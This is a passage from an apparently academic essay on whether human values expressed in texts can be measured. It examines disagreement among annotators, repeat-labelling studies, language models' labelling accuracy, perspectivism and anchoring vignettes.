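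On the 611 texts for which both people chose the reference label, the models' accuracy was 70.6 per cent, only slightly higher than on the full set, so most of their mistakes were not on texts that divide people. Many of the mistakes also went in one direction. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, reading a demand for fair treatment of everybody as kindness to particular people, but labelled only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Such a lopsided error on texts that people agree about looks like an ordinary mistake rather than another valid reading.

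Models also differ in how readily they label a text as expressing any value. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and language models draw from stories, used GPT-4o and Gemini to label the morals with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9 per cent of the morals that people had written, while Gemini found none in only 4.8 per cent. A researcher's estimate of how many of these morals express a value would therefore depend heavily on which model they used.

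Neither study ran newer models on the test used for GPT-4o. A current model might well do better than 0.165, but it couldn't agree closely with every rater, because the raters disagree with one another.

### Agreement in other collections of labels

Low agreement isn't peculiar to social media posts. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, had people label 5,270 short arguments for 54 values, with three raters per argument. For each value, the raters imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and decided whether the arguer might appeal to it in reply. Average agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance and works with any number of raters:

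alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0.49 means that the raters disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance. Their task may have been easier than scoring posts, because an argument usually offers a reason, reasons tend to reveal values, and the answers were yes or no. Kiesel and colleagues also selected 27 people after a trial period and had them label most of the arguments, so these raters had much more practice than people who scored 30 posts each.

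Kiesel and colleagues explain the remaining disagreement differently from Epstein and colleagues. They think most of it arose because 54 values are a lot to keep in mind, and they report that raters sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. They combined the labels into a single ground truth and recommend training future raters on the arguments that caused the most disagreement. On this account, much of the disagreement was error that better training could prevent. An alpha of 0.49 doesn't show whether that is right, because either confusion or well-considered differences could produce it.

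An exercise with parliamentary speeches shows how much the set-up can affect agreement. Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* describes how colleagues in a project on automated decision-making labelled 140 speeches that mention AI, choosing up to three of 67 values for each. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches, 20 in each language, had more than one rater, so the agreement figures come from a small sample. One figure, a kappa for the Finnish speeches, was above 0.2, which counts as fair, and all the others were poor.

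Pretnar Žagar gives four reasons for the raters' disagreement. The list of values was very long, and contained near-synonyms such as "compassion" and "empathy", which counted as different answers. Some raters were also quicker than others to see a value. One gave no value for 7 of the 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven. Finally, the raters had no agreed rule about whose values to label.

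Her example of the last problem is a speech in the British Parliament by Olukemi Badenoch. Badenoch said that many members enjoy driving and see driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but that she hates driving. A rater who labels Badenoch's own values might choose progress, efficiency and convenience, while one who labels the values of the members she is answering might choose autonomy and safety. Pretnar Žagar adds that both sides could claim independence, either from AI or because of it. The two raters who read the solar-storm post had a similar problem, since they weren't told whether to judge the person posting or the event.

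These four reasons count against taking poor agreement as evidence for interpretivism. A shorter list, clearer definitions and a rule about whose values to label would remove much of this disagreement, and there could still be a correct answer. Epstein and colleagues had already taken some of these precautions, so their results give better evidence than the speeches do that some disagreement remains after people understand the task.

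In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), raters labelled the topic, sentiment, emotion, argument and values in comments from a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Their agreement was high for topic but relatively low for the rest. If they had been careless or unable to follow the comments, they would have disagreed about topic too. So the disagreement seems to come from judging values, sentiment and the other categories.

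A low agreement figure can, however, result from how agreement is measured rather than from how much raters differ. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three people judged whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to a given situation. Their judgements matched 90.3 per cent of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.073. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 89.5 per cent agreement. Evidently the raters called almost everything relevant, which left little room to do better than chance.

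### How well acquaintances judge each other's values

Studies of texts can't establish how well people judge the values somebody holds. Psychologists have investigated this by comparing people's self-reports with their acquaintances' reports about them.

Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, found a median correlation of 0.47 between the two kinds of report for four broad groups of values. For the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, the median was 0.51. This is notable because values seem more private than traits such as being talkative. They then corrected the correlations for the random error in both reports:

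corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of acquaintances' reports)

The reliability of a set of reports is the share of the variation in them that isn't random error. If both reliabilities were 0.7, for example, correcting for random error would raise a correlation of 0.47 to 0.47 / 0.7, or about 0.67. Dobewall and colleagues report corrected medians that are all above 0.65, and conclude that people judge the values of those they know well "with remarkable accuracy".

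The 0.47 from Dobewall and colleagues can't be compared directly with the 0.201 between raters of posts, because it measures a different kind of agreement. Dobewall and colleagues asked whether people who say they value tradition more than others also seem that way to their acquaintances, while Epstein and colleagues asked whether two strangers put 19 values in the same order for one post.

There is a simple way to seem perceptive about a friend, which is to describe her as though she were oneself. If friends tend to be alike, the description will often be right. To find out how much this matters, psychologists compare three correlations. Suppose that Dana and Eve each describe both themselves and the other:

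- *Self–other agreement* is the correlation between Dana's description of herself and Eve's description of Dana.
- *Actual similarity* is the correlation between Dana's description of herself and Eve's description of herself.
- *Assumed similarity* is the correlation between Eve's description of herself and Eve's description of Dana.

Researchers calculate each correlation over many such pairs. Lee and colleagues (2009) calculated them for six personality traits among college students in *Similarity and assumed similarity in personality reports of well-acquainted persons*. Self–other agreement was about 0.55 for all six traits. Actual similarity was about 0.25 for two of them, openness to experience and honesty-humility (which includes sincerity and modesty).

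Projection can't account for those results. If students had described their friends by copying their own self-descriptions, agreement with the friends' self-descriptions would have been 0.25, the actual similarity between friends, instead of 0.55. The students must have known something about their friends in particular.

People do assume that others are like them, though, mostly in the traits closest to values. PsyPost's *Honesty and openness are the primary personality traits that long-term couples share* quotes the psychologist Kibeom Lee, who says that friends and partners resemble each other in honesty-humility and openness and often overestimate the resemblance. In the study of couples that PsyPost describes, assumed similarity was significantly higher than actual similarity for honesty-humility. Experiments in which people judged strangers, which is closer to reading a stranger's post,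 have also found the strongest assumed similarity for these two traits.

People can project their own traits onto others and still judge them with some accuracy. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, pairs of people who knew each other well projected their own level of moral character onto each other. They still agreed moderately well with each other's self-descriptions after the researchers controlled for both actual and assumed similarity. A rater's own values may likewise affect her reading of a post without making that reading worthless.

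These studies use a person's description of herself as the standard of accuracy, but that description may be wrong. If Dana often says she values humility, Eve may believe her, and their descriptions of Dana will match even if Dana is vain. Comparing both descriptions with Dana's behavior would be a stronger test.

Even so, the results fit the realist view of held values well. If Dana's humility affects what she does, she and Eve can both learn about it from the same events. Davidson and Dennett would expect agreement too, since Eve has years of evidence about Dana and is a much better interpreter than a stranger. The results are harder to reconcile with the view that any observer's opinion of Dana helps make her values what they are. When psychologists find that people overestimate how similar their partners are to them, they treat the overestimate as a mistake about the partner. It could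 hardly be a mistake if it helped make itself true.

The disagreements about posts don't count against any of this either, because those raters were not judging what the people who wrote the posts cared about. The friends of the woman who wrote "Not all disabilities are visible!" might all agree that she is humble, while strangers still rate her post anywhere from 0 to 6.

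## Whether the differences are stable readings or noise

Suppose one rater gives the disabilities post a 5 for humility and another gives it a 1. If both would give the same scores next month, they read the post differently, and interpretivists and realists can argue about whether either of them is wrong. If next month's scores would be 2 and 4, they may not really disagree, because neither has a settled view. Inter-rater agreement is low in both cases, so it can't settle the dispute between interpretivists and realists.

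### The parts of a score

A researcher can think of each score as the sum of three parts:

score = shared part + personal part + momentary part

- The *shared part* is the score that readers in general would give the text.
- The *personal part* is how far one reader's usual score for that text lies above or below the shared part.
- The *momentary part* is whatever changes when the same reader scores the same text again, perhaps because she is tired or misreads a word.

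For example, readers in general might give the disabilities post a 3 for humility. One rater usually scores it a point higher, so her personal part is +1. A momentary +1 today brings her score to 5, and a momentary −2 a month later brings it to 2.

Variance measures how widely scores spread out. If the three parts vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, and each part accounts for a share of the total. Two scores for the same text are correlated only because of the parts they have in common. Two raters have the shared part in common, while one rater on two occasions has both the shared part and her personal part in common. If the shares add up to 1, then:

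inter-rater agreement = shared

intra-rater agreement = shared + personal

The table gives two imaginary groups of raters.

| | Raters with personal readings | Raters who differ only by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Personal | 0.3 | 0 |
| Momentary | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Inter-rater agreement | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Intra-rater agreement | 0.5 | 0.2 |

To tell these groups apart, the same people would have to score the same texts again. Comparing one rater with another wouldn't reveal the difference, and recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because averaging over many people removes personal readings along with the noise. Epstein and colleagues report no repeat readings, so their figures don't directly show how much of the disagreement was personal.

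Psychologists call this way of dividing up scores *generalizability theory*. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed it to find out how far a test result would hold up with a different examiner or on a different day. It also separates a rater's tendency to give everything high scores from her unusual response to one text, and only the unusual response is a distinctive reading of that text.

Readings of that kind are easy to overlook. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 34 per cent of the variance in correctness scores, and differences between raters for only about 1 per cent. The study concludes that disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions, not the raters. But the 1 per cent covers only how strict each rater was overall. If a rater is harsh about one answer and generous about another,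 her average can look ordinary, and the ways she differs from other raters are counted in the remaining 65 per cent, together with the noise.

The psychologist David Kenny's *social relations model* makes the same distinction for people who rate one another. When Eve rates Dana's humility, her rating depends on how Eve sees people in general, how people in general see Dana, and how Eve sees Dana in particular. If Eve rates a post instead, the third part is her particular reading of the post. To separate that reading from error, a researcher needs repeat ratings or several questions about the same thing.

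### How well a perfect consensus model could do

The personalised model built by Epstein and colleagues agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with one another (0.334 against 0.201). This does not prove that each rater has a distinct perspective that the model has learned, because a model could achieve the same result even if raters differed only by noise.

Suppose there are no personal readings, and a model predicts the shared part of every score perfectly. If the shared part makes up 0.201 of the variance, the model's correlation with one rater is:

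shared variance / (spread of the shared part × spread of the scores) = 0.201 / (√0.201 × 1) = √0.201 ≈ 0.45

The model does better than a second rater because its predictions, unlike another person's scores, contain no noise. All the models in the study scored well below 0.45, so on this calculation each could have reached its score without information about individual perspectives.

Most of the improvement came from predicting the consensus. The model fine-tuned on consensus labels accounts for about 0.09 of the gain of about 0.13 over human agreement, and personalisation added about 0.04.

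This arithmetic is only illustrative, because 0.201 is an average of rank correlations and not a share of variance. One check suggests that the formula is too optimistic. It implies that the correlation between one rater and the average of *k* others should be:

shared / √(shared + (1 − shared) / *k*)

With five other raters, which was typical, this gives about 0.33. Epstein and colleagues found 0.260.

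Averaging over posts also lowers the highest score a consensus model can reach. Suppose that raters' scores correlate at 0.4 on half of the posts and at 0 on the other half, for an average of 0.2. A perfect consensus model would reach √0.4, or 0.63, on the first half and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.32. A score of 0.334 would then be slightly too high for any consensus model, and would be evidence of personal readings. So beating human agreement isn't enough to establish that raters had distinct perspectives, but the calculation doesn't rule them out.

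The gain of 0.04 is more relevant. If raters differed only by noise, a rater's answers to the 25 calibration questions wouldn't help predict her other scores, so any gain that comes from those answers is evidence of something stable in the rater. But Epstein and colleagues don't report how the random forests perform without the answers. The forests also use the fine-tuned model's scores for all 19 values, so they could have learned to correct mistakes that model makes for raters in general. A simple control would be to replace each rater's answers with another rater's. If the gain disappeared, that would show it depended on the rater's own answers.

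Epstein and colleagues point out that personalisation changed the predictions most for humility, caring and dependability, the values on which raters differed most, and least for personal security. This is weaker support than it seems, because raters nearly always gave personal security a 0, so personalisation had little room to change the forests' predictions.

Better evidence comes from their finding that raters' own values predicted their readings for 8 of the 19 values. There is no reason to expect momentary noise to correlate with raters' values, so some of the disagreement must be stable. The finding doesn't show how much is stable, or whether the stable part concerns particular posts or only a general tendency to see achievement everywhere.

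### Asking the same person twice

Researchers in language technology rarely measure intra-rater agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 relevant papers that reported it. More than half of these were about machine translation.

They then ran an experiment with four tasks. Raters decided whether a message was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" doesn't). For each task, the researchers chose 50 texts on which earlier raters had often disagreed. Thirty Americans began the experiment, and 16 of them labelled everything again two weeks later. The researchers left this gap to stop people from answering from memory. Earlier studies had found that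 people become less consistent as the gap grows.

The table's agreement figures come from *Consistency is Key*. The last column divides how often raters disagreed with themselves by how often they disagreed with each other.

| Task | Agreement between two raters | Agreement of one rater with herself | Self-disagreement / disagreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.81 |
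| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.85 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.66 |
| Whether an expression refers | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.82 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.77 |

Raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time and one another about a third of the time. If they had differed only by noise, the ratio in the last column would be 1. For the imaginary raters with personal readings, it would be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. Chance agreement inflates both agreement percentages, so it affects their ratio much less. As a rough estimate, about three quarters of the disagreement between these raters came from each rater's own inconsistency, and the rest from stable differences between them.

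By the ratio in the table, the most stable differences of opinion were about whether one sentence follows from another, which people usually regard as an objective question. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected more stable differences in the social tasks, offensiveness and sentiment, than in the linguistic ones, but their results didn't support this.

None of the tasks involved values, the sample was small, and some of the inconsistency may have come from inattention. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a single reading shows a person's perspective. If raters waver this much about whether a message is offensive, they probably don't have a firm view of how much humility a stranger's post expresses on a scale from 0 to 6.

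Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed interpreting the two kinds of agreement together. If raters disagree with one another but are consistent with themselves, the task is probably subjective. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications didn't explain the agreement figures. Their agreement with each other was also low, between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Repeat labels can show that a difference is stable, but the researchers couldn't reliably tell why.

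Raters on other tasks have been much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. They agreed modestly with each other on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373. But when they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, the new rating was always within one point of the earlier one. This suggests that raters have stable personal standards, although staying within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale.

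*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports nearly the reverse. Two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their second scores correlated at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores, but at 0.678 with each other. The simple three-part model can't produce this result, because it assumes that the parts stay the same size, and so nobody agrees more with another person than with herself. Here the sizes evidently changed. Perhaps the two raters had come to understand the task in the same way. If so, much of their early disagreement was the kind that practice can remove, as realists would expect.

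Not every change between occasions is a mistake, either. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) compares three sets of labels that one person gave to the same material, months apart. The changes were not concentrated in a few hard passages. In 8 of the 15 unstable passages, two of the sets used the same two labels in opposite order on neighbouring blocks of text. The person seems to have had the same ideas about each passage's function but placed them differently each time. A researcher who counts all such changes as random error will overestimate how careless raters are.

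### Testing for one truth or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a fuller model of how a rater arrives at a label. It includes:

- μ<sub>j</sub>, the true label of text *j*
- β<sub>j</sub>, how difficult or ambiguous the text is for everyone
- ρ<sub>i</sub>, rater *i*'s lasting tendencies, such as expertise or carelessness
- σ<sub>ijt</sub>, whatever affects that rater on occasion *t*

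To allow for different truths for different raters, they replace μ<sub>j</sub> with:

μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>

Here δ<sub>ij</sub> is the stable difference between rater *i*'s interpretation of text *j* and the shared one, which is close to what an interpretivist means by a different reading. The model also allows for mistakes. In one of their examples, two raters both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly misses it. She gets the label wrong by her own standard, so the model counts her errors under ρ<sub>i</sub>, not δ<sub>ij</sub>.

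They tried the model on an existing collection in which four people had labelled 500 pairs of sentences. The raters decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same raters judged whether everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, were valid, without knowing who had written them.

Chew and colleagues then estimated what made a judge more or less likely to accept a label:

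| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How readily the judge accepted labels in general | 1.16 |
| The pair of sentences | 0.94 |
| The particular combination of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| The person who gave the label | 0.02 |

The researchers set out in advance what each result would mean. If there is one shared truth, the variance between texts should be much larger than the other sources of variance. If each rater has an individual truth, the variance between labellers and between combinations of labeller and judge should be much larger than the variance between texts.

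The results match neither pattern, but Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, because judges differed so much in strictness and some people consistently accepted each other's labels. That conclusion seems too strong, since texts mattered about four times as much as combinations of people. A strict judge may also accept fewer labels than a lenient one without understanding any particular sentence differently.

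Even the 0.23 may overstate how much people fall into groups that read the same way. In four of the 16 combinations, a person judges her own labels, and people may simply find their own explanations convincing. The analysis also has no separate term for one judge's response to one text, so it tests for δ<sub>ij</sub> only indirectly.

Chew and colleagues also compared two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of error were about nine times higher for ambiguous texts. Some link was to be expected, because they identified ambiguous texts partly from the labels. When they counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it, the odds of error were lower for ambiguous texts, about 0.68 times those for other texts. They suggest that raters saw their own answers to ambiguous questions as coherent even when others disagreed.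 Another possible explanation is that any answer is easier to defend when the text supports more than one.

They estimate that a typical rater later rejected only about 7 per cent of her own labels. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, a quarter of labels changed, but the tasks were different. Accepting an answer with its reason printed alongside is easier than arriving at the same answer again. A rater who once gave the disabilities post a 5 for humility might still accept her old explanation even if she would now give the post a 2. Acceptance therefore shows only that a rater finds her earlier reading reasonable.

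Chew and colleagues caution that lasting patterns of agreement can have several causes. Two people may agree because they had the same training or because they use the same shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another when both contain the same words. One group may also know more than the other. The researchers recommend that future projects collect repeat labels and have more raters label the same texts.

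### Predicting a reader's labels from her other labels

If a model can use a person's labels on other texts to predict how she will read a new one, something about her must be stable, because noise can't be predicted from those labels.

*Taking a SEAT* tests this with five computer science students and 50 comments from the Dutch energy survey. The students' agreement on values was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.014). The researchers then used Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict which values each student had found in each comment. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the labels the student chose and adds few others.

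Without any information about the student, the model's average F1 was 0.217. It rose to about 0.35, with gains for all five students, when the model received the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for the comment, along with nine similar comments that the student had labelled in full. Giving it only one of these kinds of label, such as emotion, didn't reliably help.

This result favours stable readings, but the nine examples included the student's *value* labels, so the model may have learned which values she tended to choose. A student who finds care for nature in nearly every comment about energy is easy to predict, even if she has no distinctive reading of any one comment. Anyone's account of a comment's topic and argument might also have helped a small model understand it, but the study did not test the model with another student's labels.

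The student whose labels were easiest to predict, with an F1 of 0.444, also knew the most about value theory. The researchers suggest that her familiarity with the theory made her labels more systematic. Some of the apparent noise in the other students' labels may therefore come from a vague grasp of the concepts. Her training might equally have brought her labels closer to those of other trained readers.

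Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict which arguments would divide raters. One argument in their data was that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One rater connected this with universalism, and another with achievement and personal security. The study used eight values and the four raters who had labelled the most arguments in common.

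The researchers compared two methods of predicting when raters would disagree about a value. In the *inferred* method, they trained models to predict each rater's value labels, and expected disagreement wherever the predictions differed. In the *direct* method, they trained models to predict disagreement from the argument alone.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Inferred from models of individual raters | 0.25 to 0.36 |
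| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Direct prediction of disagreement | 0.65 to 0.80 |

The inferred method apparently did worse than random guessing, but the comparison may be unfair. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for the direct method by adding paraphrases, which they couldn't do for the inferred method. They seem to have tested the guesses on balanced data, because the precision of guessing was steady at about a half, and it normally equals the share of arguments that divide raters. If only a quarter of the original arguments divided the raters, guessing would have had an F1 of about 0.33 on those arguments, roughly the same as the inferred method's.

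The method still performed badly. One possible reason is that errors in the models of individual raters can look like disagreements between the raters. Suppose that two raters agree about an argument, and that the model of each rater is right 80 per cent of the time. If the models make mistakes independently, and each label is a yes or a no, their predictions will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time, and the method will report a disagreement that doesn't exist. Its failure therefore shows that these models hadn't captured the raters' readings well enough to be useful, but not that raters lack stable readings.

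The success of the direct method shows that arguments that divide people have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't show that each person reads them in a stable way. An interpretivist might say that these texts leave the most for the reader to decide. But texts on which every reader wavers from day to day would also divide raters, and a model could learn to spot them even if nobody had a stable reading of any of them. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that noise can be mistaken for subjectivity in their data.

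### Stable readings and stable mistakes

The individual version of interpretivism needs at least some stability in a reader's scores, because it depends on what she would find in a post if she were attentive and informed. If her careful scores for humility drifted between 0 and 6 from week to week without her learning anything new, there would be no particular degree of humility that she would find. An interpretivist could reply that the post expresses something different for her each week, but then none of her careful scores could be wrong.

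Realists, however, can accept that the differences between raters are stable, to any degree. A rater who believes that humility means being shy will give the disabilities post a low score every time, so her intra-rater agreement will be excellent. The personal part of her score contains her misunderstanding as well as any insight she has, and repeating the measurement can't separate them.

A researcher could learn more by changing what the rater knows between the two readings. They might correct the rater's idea of humility, or show her the reasons of someone who scored the post differently. If the rater then changes her score and says she had missed something, the earlier difference came from a mistake by her own standards. If she keeps her score, the difference probably doesn't come from a misunderstanding, though a realist may still think she is wrong.

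## Whether values can be measured if readers help constitute them

Suppose the interpretivists are right, and a rater who knows what humility is and has heard the other side's reasons still finds little humility in the disabilities post because, for her, there is little in it. This creates problems for a researcher who wants to measure what the post expresses. The rater's score may be incapable of being wrong, may describe her rather than the post, and may not be comparable with anyone else's score. Disagreement between readers may also never have been a good reason to accept interpretivism.

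These difficulties mainly concern texts. Interpretationists about held values have less trouble with them, because their standard is what a very well-informed interpreter would conclude, and a questionnaire's result or a friend's judgment can easily differ from that.

### Whether a reader can be wrong

A scale that was right whatever it showed could not measure weight. In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a case that seems to have this defect. A man wants to keep a diary of a recurring sensation. He concentrates on the sensation, names it "S", and writes "S" on every day he has it. One day he feels something and wonders whether it is S again. He has only his impression to go by, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of being right here. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*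 explains that this conclusion rests on the idea that a word has meaning only if people can use it correctly or incorrectly.

If a post expresses exactly as much humility as a reader feels it does, her scores are like the entries in the diary. She can give the post a 5 one day and a 1 the next morning, and neither score can be a mistake.

Wittgenstein's own target is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, he argues against a language that only its speaker could ever understand, because its words refer to things that only the speaker can know. A personal code doesn't qualify, because other people could in principle decipher it. The article adds that every reading of the argument is controversial, including its own. The rater learned the word "humility" from other people and can explain to them why she finds it in a post, so her use of the word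 is at most a personal code. Scores are immune to error only under a crude version of interpretivism, in which her impression settles the matter.

Most interpretivists would prefer the response-dependent version, in which a reader is wrong when her score differs from the one she would give if she were attentive and informed. Chew and colleagues use a similar standard when they let raters reject their own labels.

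But somebody has to decide which of her judgements was the attentive one. If she decides, she is only checking one impression against another, which Wittgenstein compares to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Her decision may also depend on how self-critical she is. Rough estimates from Chew and colleagues, based on only four people, imply that a rater one standard deviation more self-critical than average would reject about 21 per cent of her own labels, while a rater one standard deviation less self-critical than average would reject about 2 per cent. The second rater may just be easier to please, so her lower rate is not good evidence that she is ten times as accurate.

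The interpretivist therefore needs signs of attention and knowledge that don't depend on the reader's opinion of her own reading. Some are easy to find. A rater who overlooks the "Not" in "Not all disabilities are visible!" has misread the post by anyone's standard. Epstein and colleagues excluded people who failed simple attention checks, such as typing the number shown in a picture.

A reader may have no settled judgement about some texts, even when she pays attention. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with the remark "Oh, that's just perfect." Two imaginary raters keep changing their minds about whether it is offensive, and each later rejects whatever they said. Under the response-dependent definition, such a text has no score for either rater, so a researcher should report that instead of using the latest answer.

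Screening raters also requires assuming that a training post expresses its intended value whoever reads it. Epstein and colleagues corrected raters who missed that value. Suppose one of these raters had understood the instructions and sincerely found no trace of the value. If what a post expresses always depends on the individual reader, she may have been right about what it expressed for her. The researchers could say that her answer shows she hasn't grasped the concept, but that implies that everyone who has grasped it will find the value in the post, which is nearly the same assumption.

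Perspectivists can't easily do without such posts. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers who want to keep disagreement still have to remove spam and careless answers, and can't use low agreement to identify them. They recommend, among other methods, including items on which no reasonable person could disagree.

Interpretivists can allow for error only if some of what a text expresses is the same for every competent reader. If they held that all of it varied from reader to reader, they would have no good way to tell whether a reader's answer reflected a different perspective or a careless click.

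### Whether the label describes the reader

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A rater may honestly report what she sees in a post, but her sincerity is a fact about her, not about the post. Valette thinks that perspectivists have stopped annotating texts and started annotating annotators. If they want to do that, he says, they should also ask whether the annotators are tired, hungry or worried about the future. A psychologist might consider these facts as relevant as a rater's culture and expertise, which perspectivists already take into account.

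One of his two broader criticisms is that perspectivism resembles the postmodern view that there are many truths, all equal, which he associates with pseudoscience and post-truth politics. The comparison seems overstated, and he concedes that perspectivists don't offer alternative scientific truths. Someone can believe that a post's humility varies with the reader without believing that its word count or the facts about vaccines do.

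Valette also criticises the working conditions. Labelling is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, much like work on a production line, and keeping everyone's labels does nothing to change that. He suspects that these conditions cause some of the variation that perspectivists value. Epstein and colleagues paid their raters $15 for about an hour, in which they did the training, scored 30 posts and answered the 25 calibration questions. That left less than two minutes for each post, so some apparent differences of perspective may come from haste.

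The best reply to the charge about sincerity is that a relation between two things can be measured, just as a property of one thing can. The same tyre grips dry asphalt well and ice badly, so an engineer reporting friction has to name both the rubber and the road surface. Similarly, saying that a post expresses humility to degree 4 for a certain reader describes both the post and the reader.

The reply can also satisfy the causal account of validity, which requires an attribute to exist and affect the score. A tyre has a certain grip on a road before anyone brakes. A reader may likewise be disposed to find humility in a post before she rates it, and this disposition helps cause her score.

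Researchers can check whether labels describe more than the reader by having each person rate many posts. If a rater gave every post a 4 for humility, her labels would contain information about her but none about the posts. The personalised labels that Epstein and colleagues predicted clearly depend on the posts too. For most values, the most important input to the prediction was the consensus score for that value in that post, ahead of any of the reader's 25 answers. Valette's phrase about annotating annotators therefore doesn't describe these labels well.

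However, the relation is hardest to measure for readers with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) put together what they call the largest collection so far of perspectivist datasets with ratings on ordered scales, and tested several kinds of algorithm on it. The algorithms generally predicted a rater's labels better if she tended to agree with others, but not significantly better if she had labelled more texts. Perhaps many of the unusual raters were careless, so there was little to learn about them, or perhaps the algorithms mostly learned the consensus. Either way, personalised labels are least reliable for the people whose readings a consensus label would misrepresent most.

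Some recent defenders of perspectivism distinguish sincere answers from correct ones. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes subjectivity as having several valid ground truths, and treats it separately from errors that raters make because they misunderstood the guidelines or stopped paying attention. This distinction is right, but a researcher can't use it alone to determine which of two conflicting labels is an error.

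Valette's main charge therefore holds against anyone who presents one person's readings as the truth about the posts without saying whose readings they are, but not against someone who reports each label as a particular reader's interpretation.

His own proposals would change what researchers measure. He would like them to label units larger than single sentences or messages, such as all the posts of someone known for hate speech and not just the explicitly hateful ones. He also recommends texts that already come with a label, such as reviews with ratings. For values, this might mean judging the writer of the disabilities post by everything she has written, or collecting posts from people who have answered Schwartz's questionnaire. Both would be worth doing and would avoid some of the tedium he objects to. But they would provide evidence about the values a writer holds, while the raters disagreed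 about what one post expresses.

### Whether two readers' scores can be compared

If one rater gives a post 5 for humility and another gives it 2, the first may find more humility in it, or she may just be more generous with high numbers. Psychologists say that an instrument has *measurement invariance* if it works in the same way for everyone who uses it. The chance of each answer then depends only on the level of the attribute, and not on who is answering:

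P(answer | level, person) = P(answer | level)

Comparisons can go wrong without invariance. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but its people report by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where medical facilities are poor and lives are shorter, report very little. Going by these reports, Bihar would seem the healthier place. Presumably people in Kerala are quicker to count a complaint as an illness.

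King and colleagues correct for such differences with *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented people. One of their surveys worked as follows:

1. Respondents said how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".
2. They used the same scale to rate five invented people who lack clean drinking water. Alison, for example, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win. Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition. Moses can't vote, thinks that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.
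3. The researchers replaced each respondent's answer about herself with its position among her answers about the invented people. With just these three, she would get a 1 if she rated herself below Moses, a 2 if level with him, a 3 if between Moses and Jane, and so on up to a 7 if above Alison.

They tried this in 2002 with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office, but on the uncorrected scale they reported having less say in government than the Chinese did. However, 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses, and the correction reversed the result.

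The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a person uses the scale the same way for herself as for the people in the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives the level described in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues say the second assumption implies that the attribute exists and has a consistent meaning across cultures. If it had completely different meanings in different places, they say, no procedure could produce comparable measures.

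Vignette equivalence is plausible when plain facts determine the level being rated. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* describes a health survey in which respondents rated the mobility of Paul, who runs 20 kilometres twice a week, and Mary, who jogs four. Hardly anyone could think Mary is the fitter runner. An interpretivist will deny that such facts determine how much humility a post expresses.

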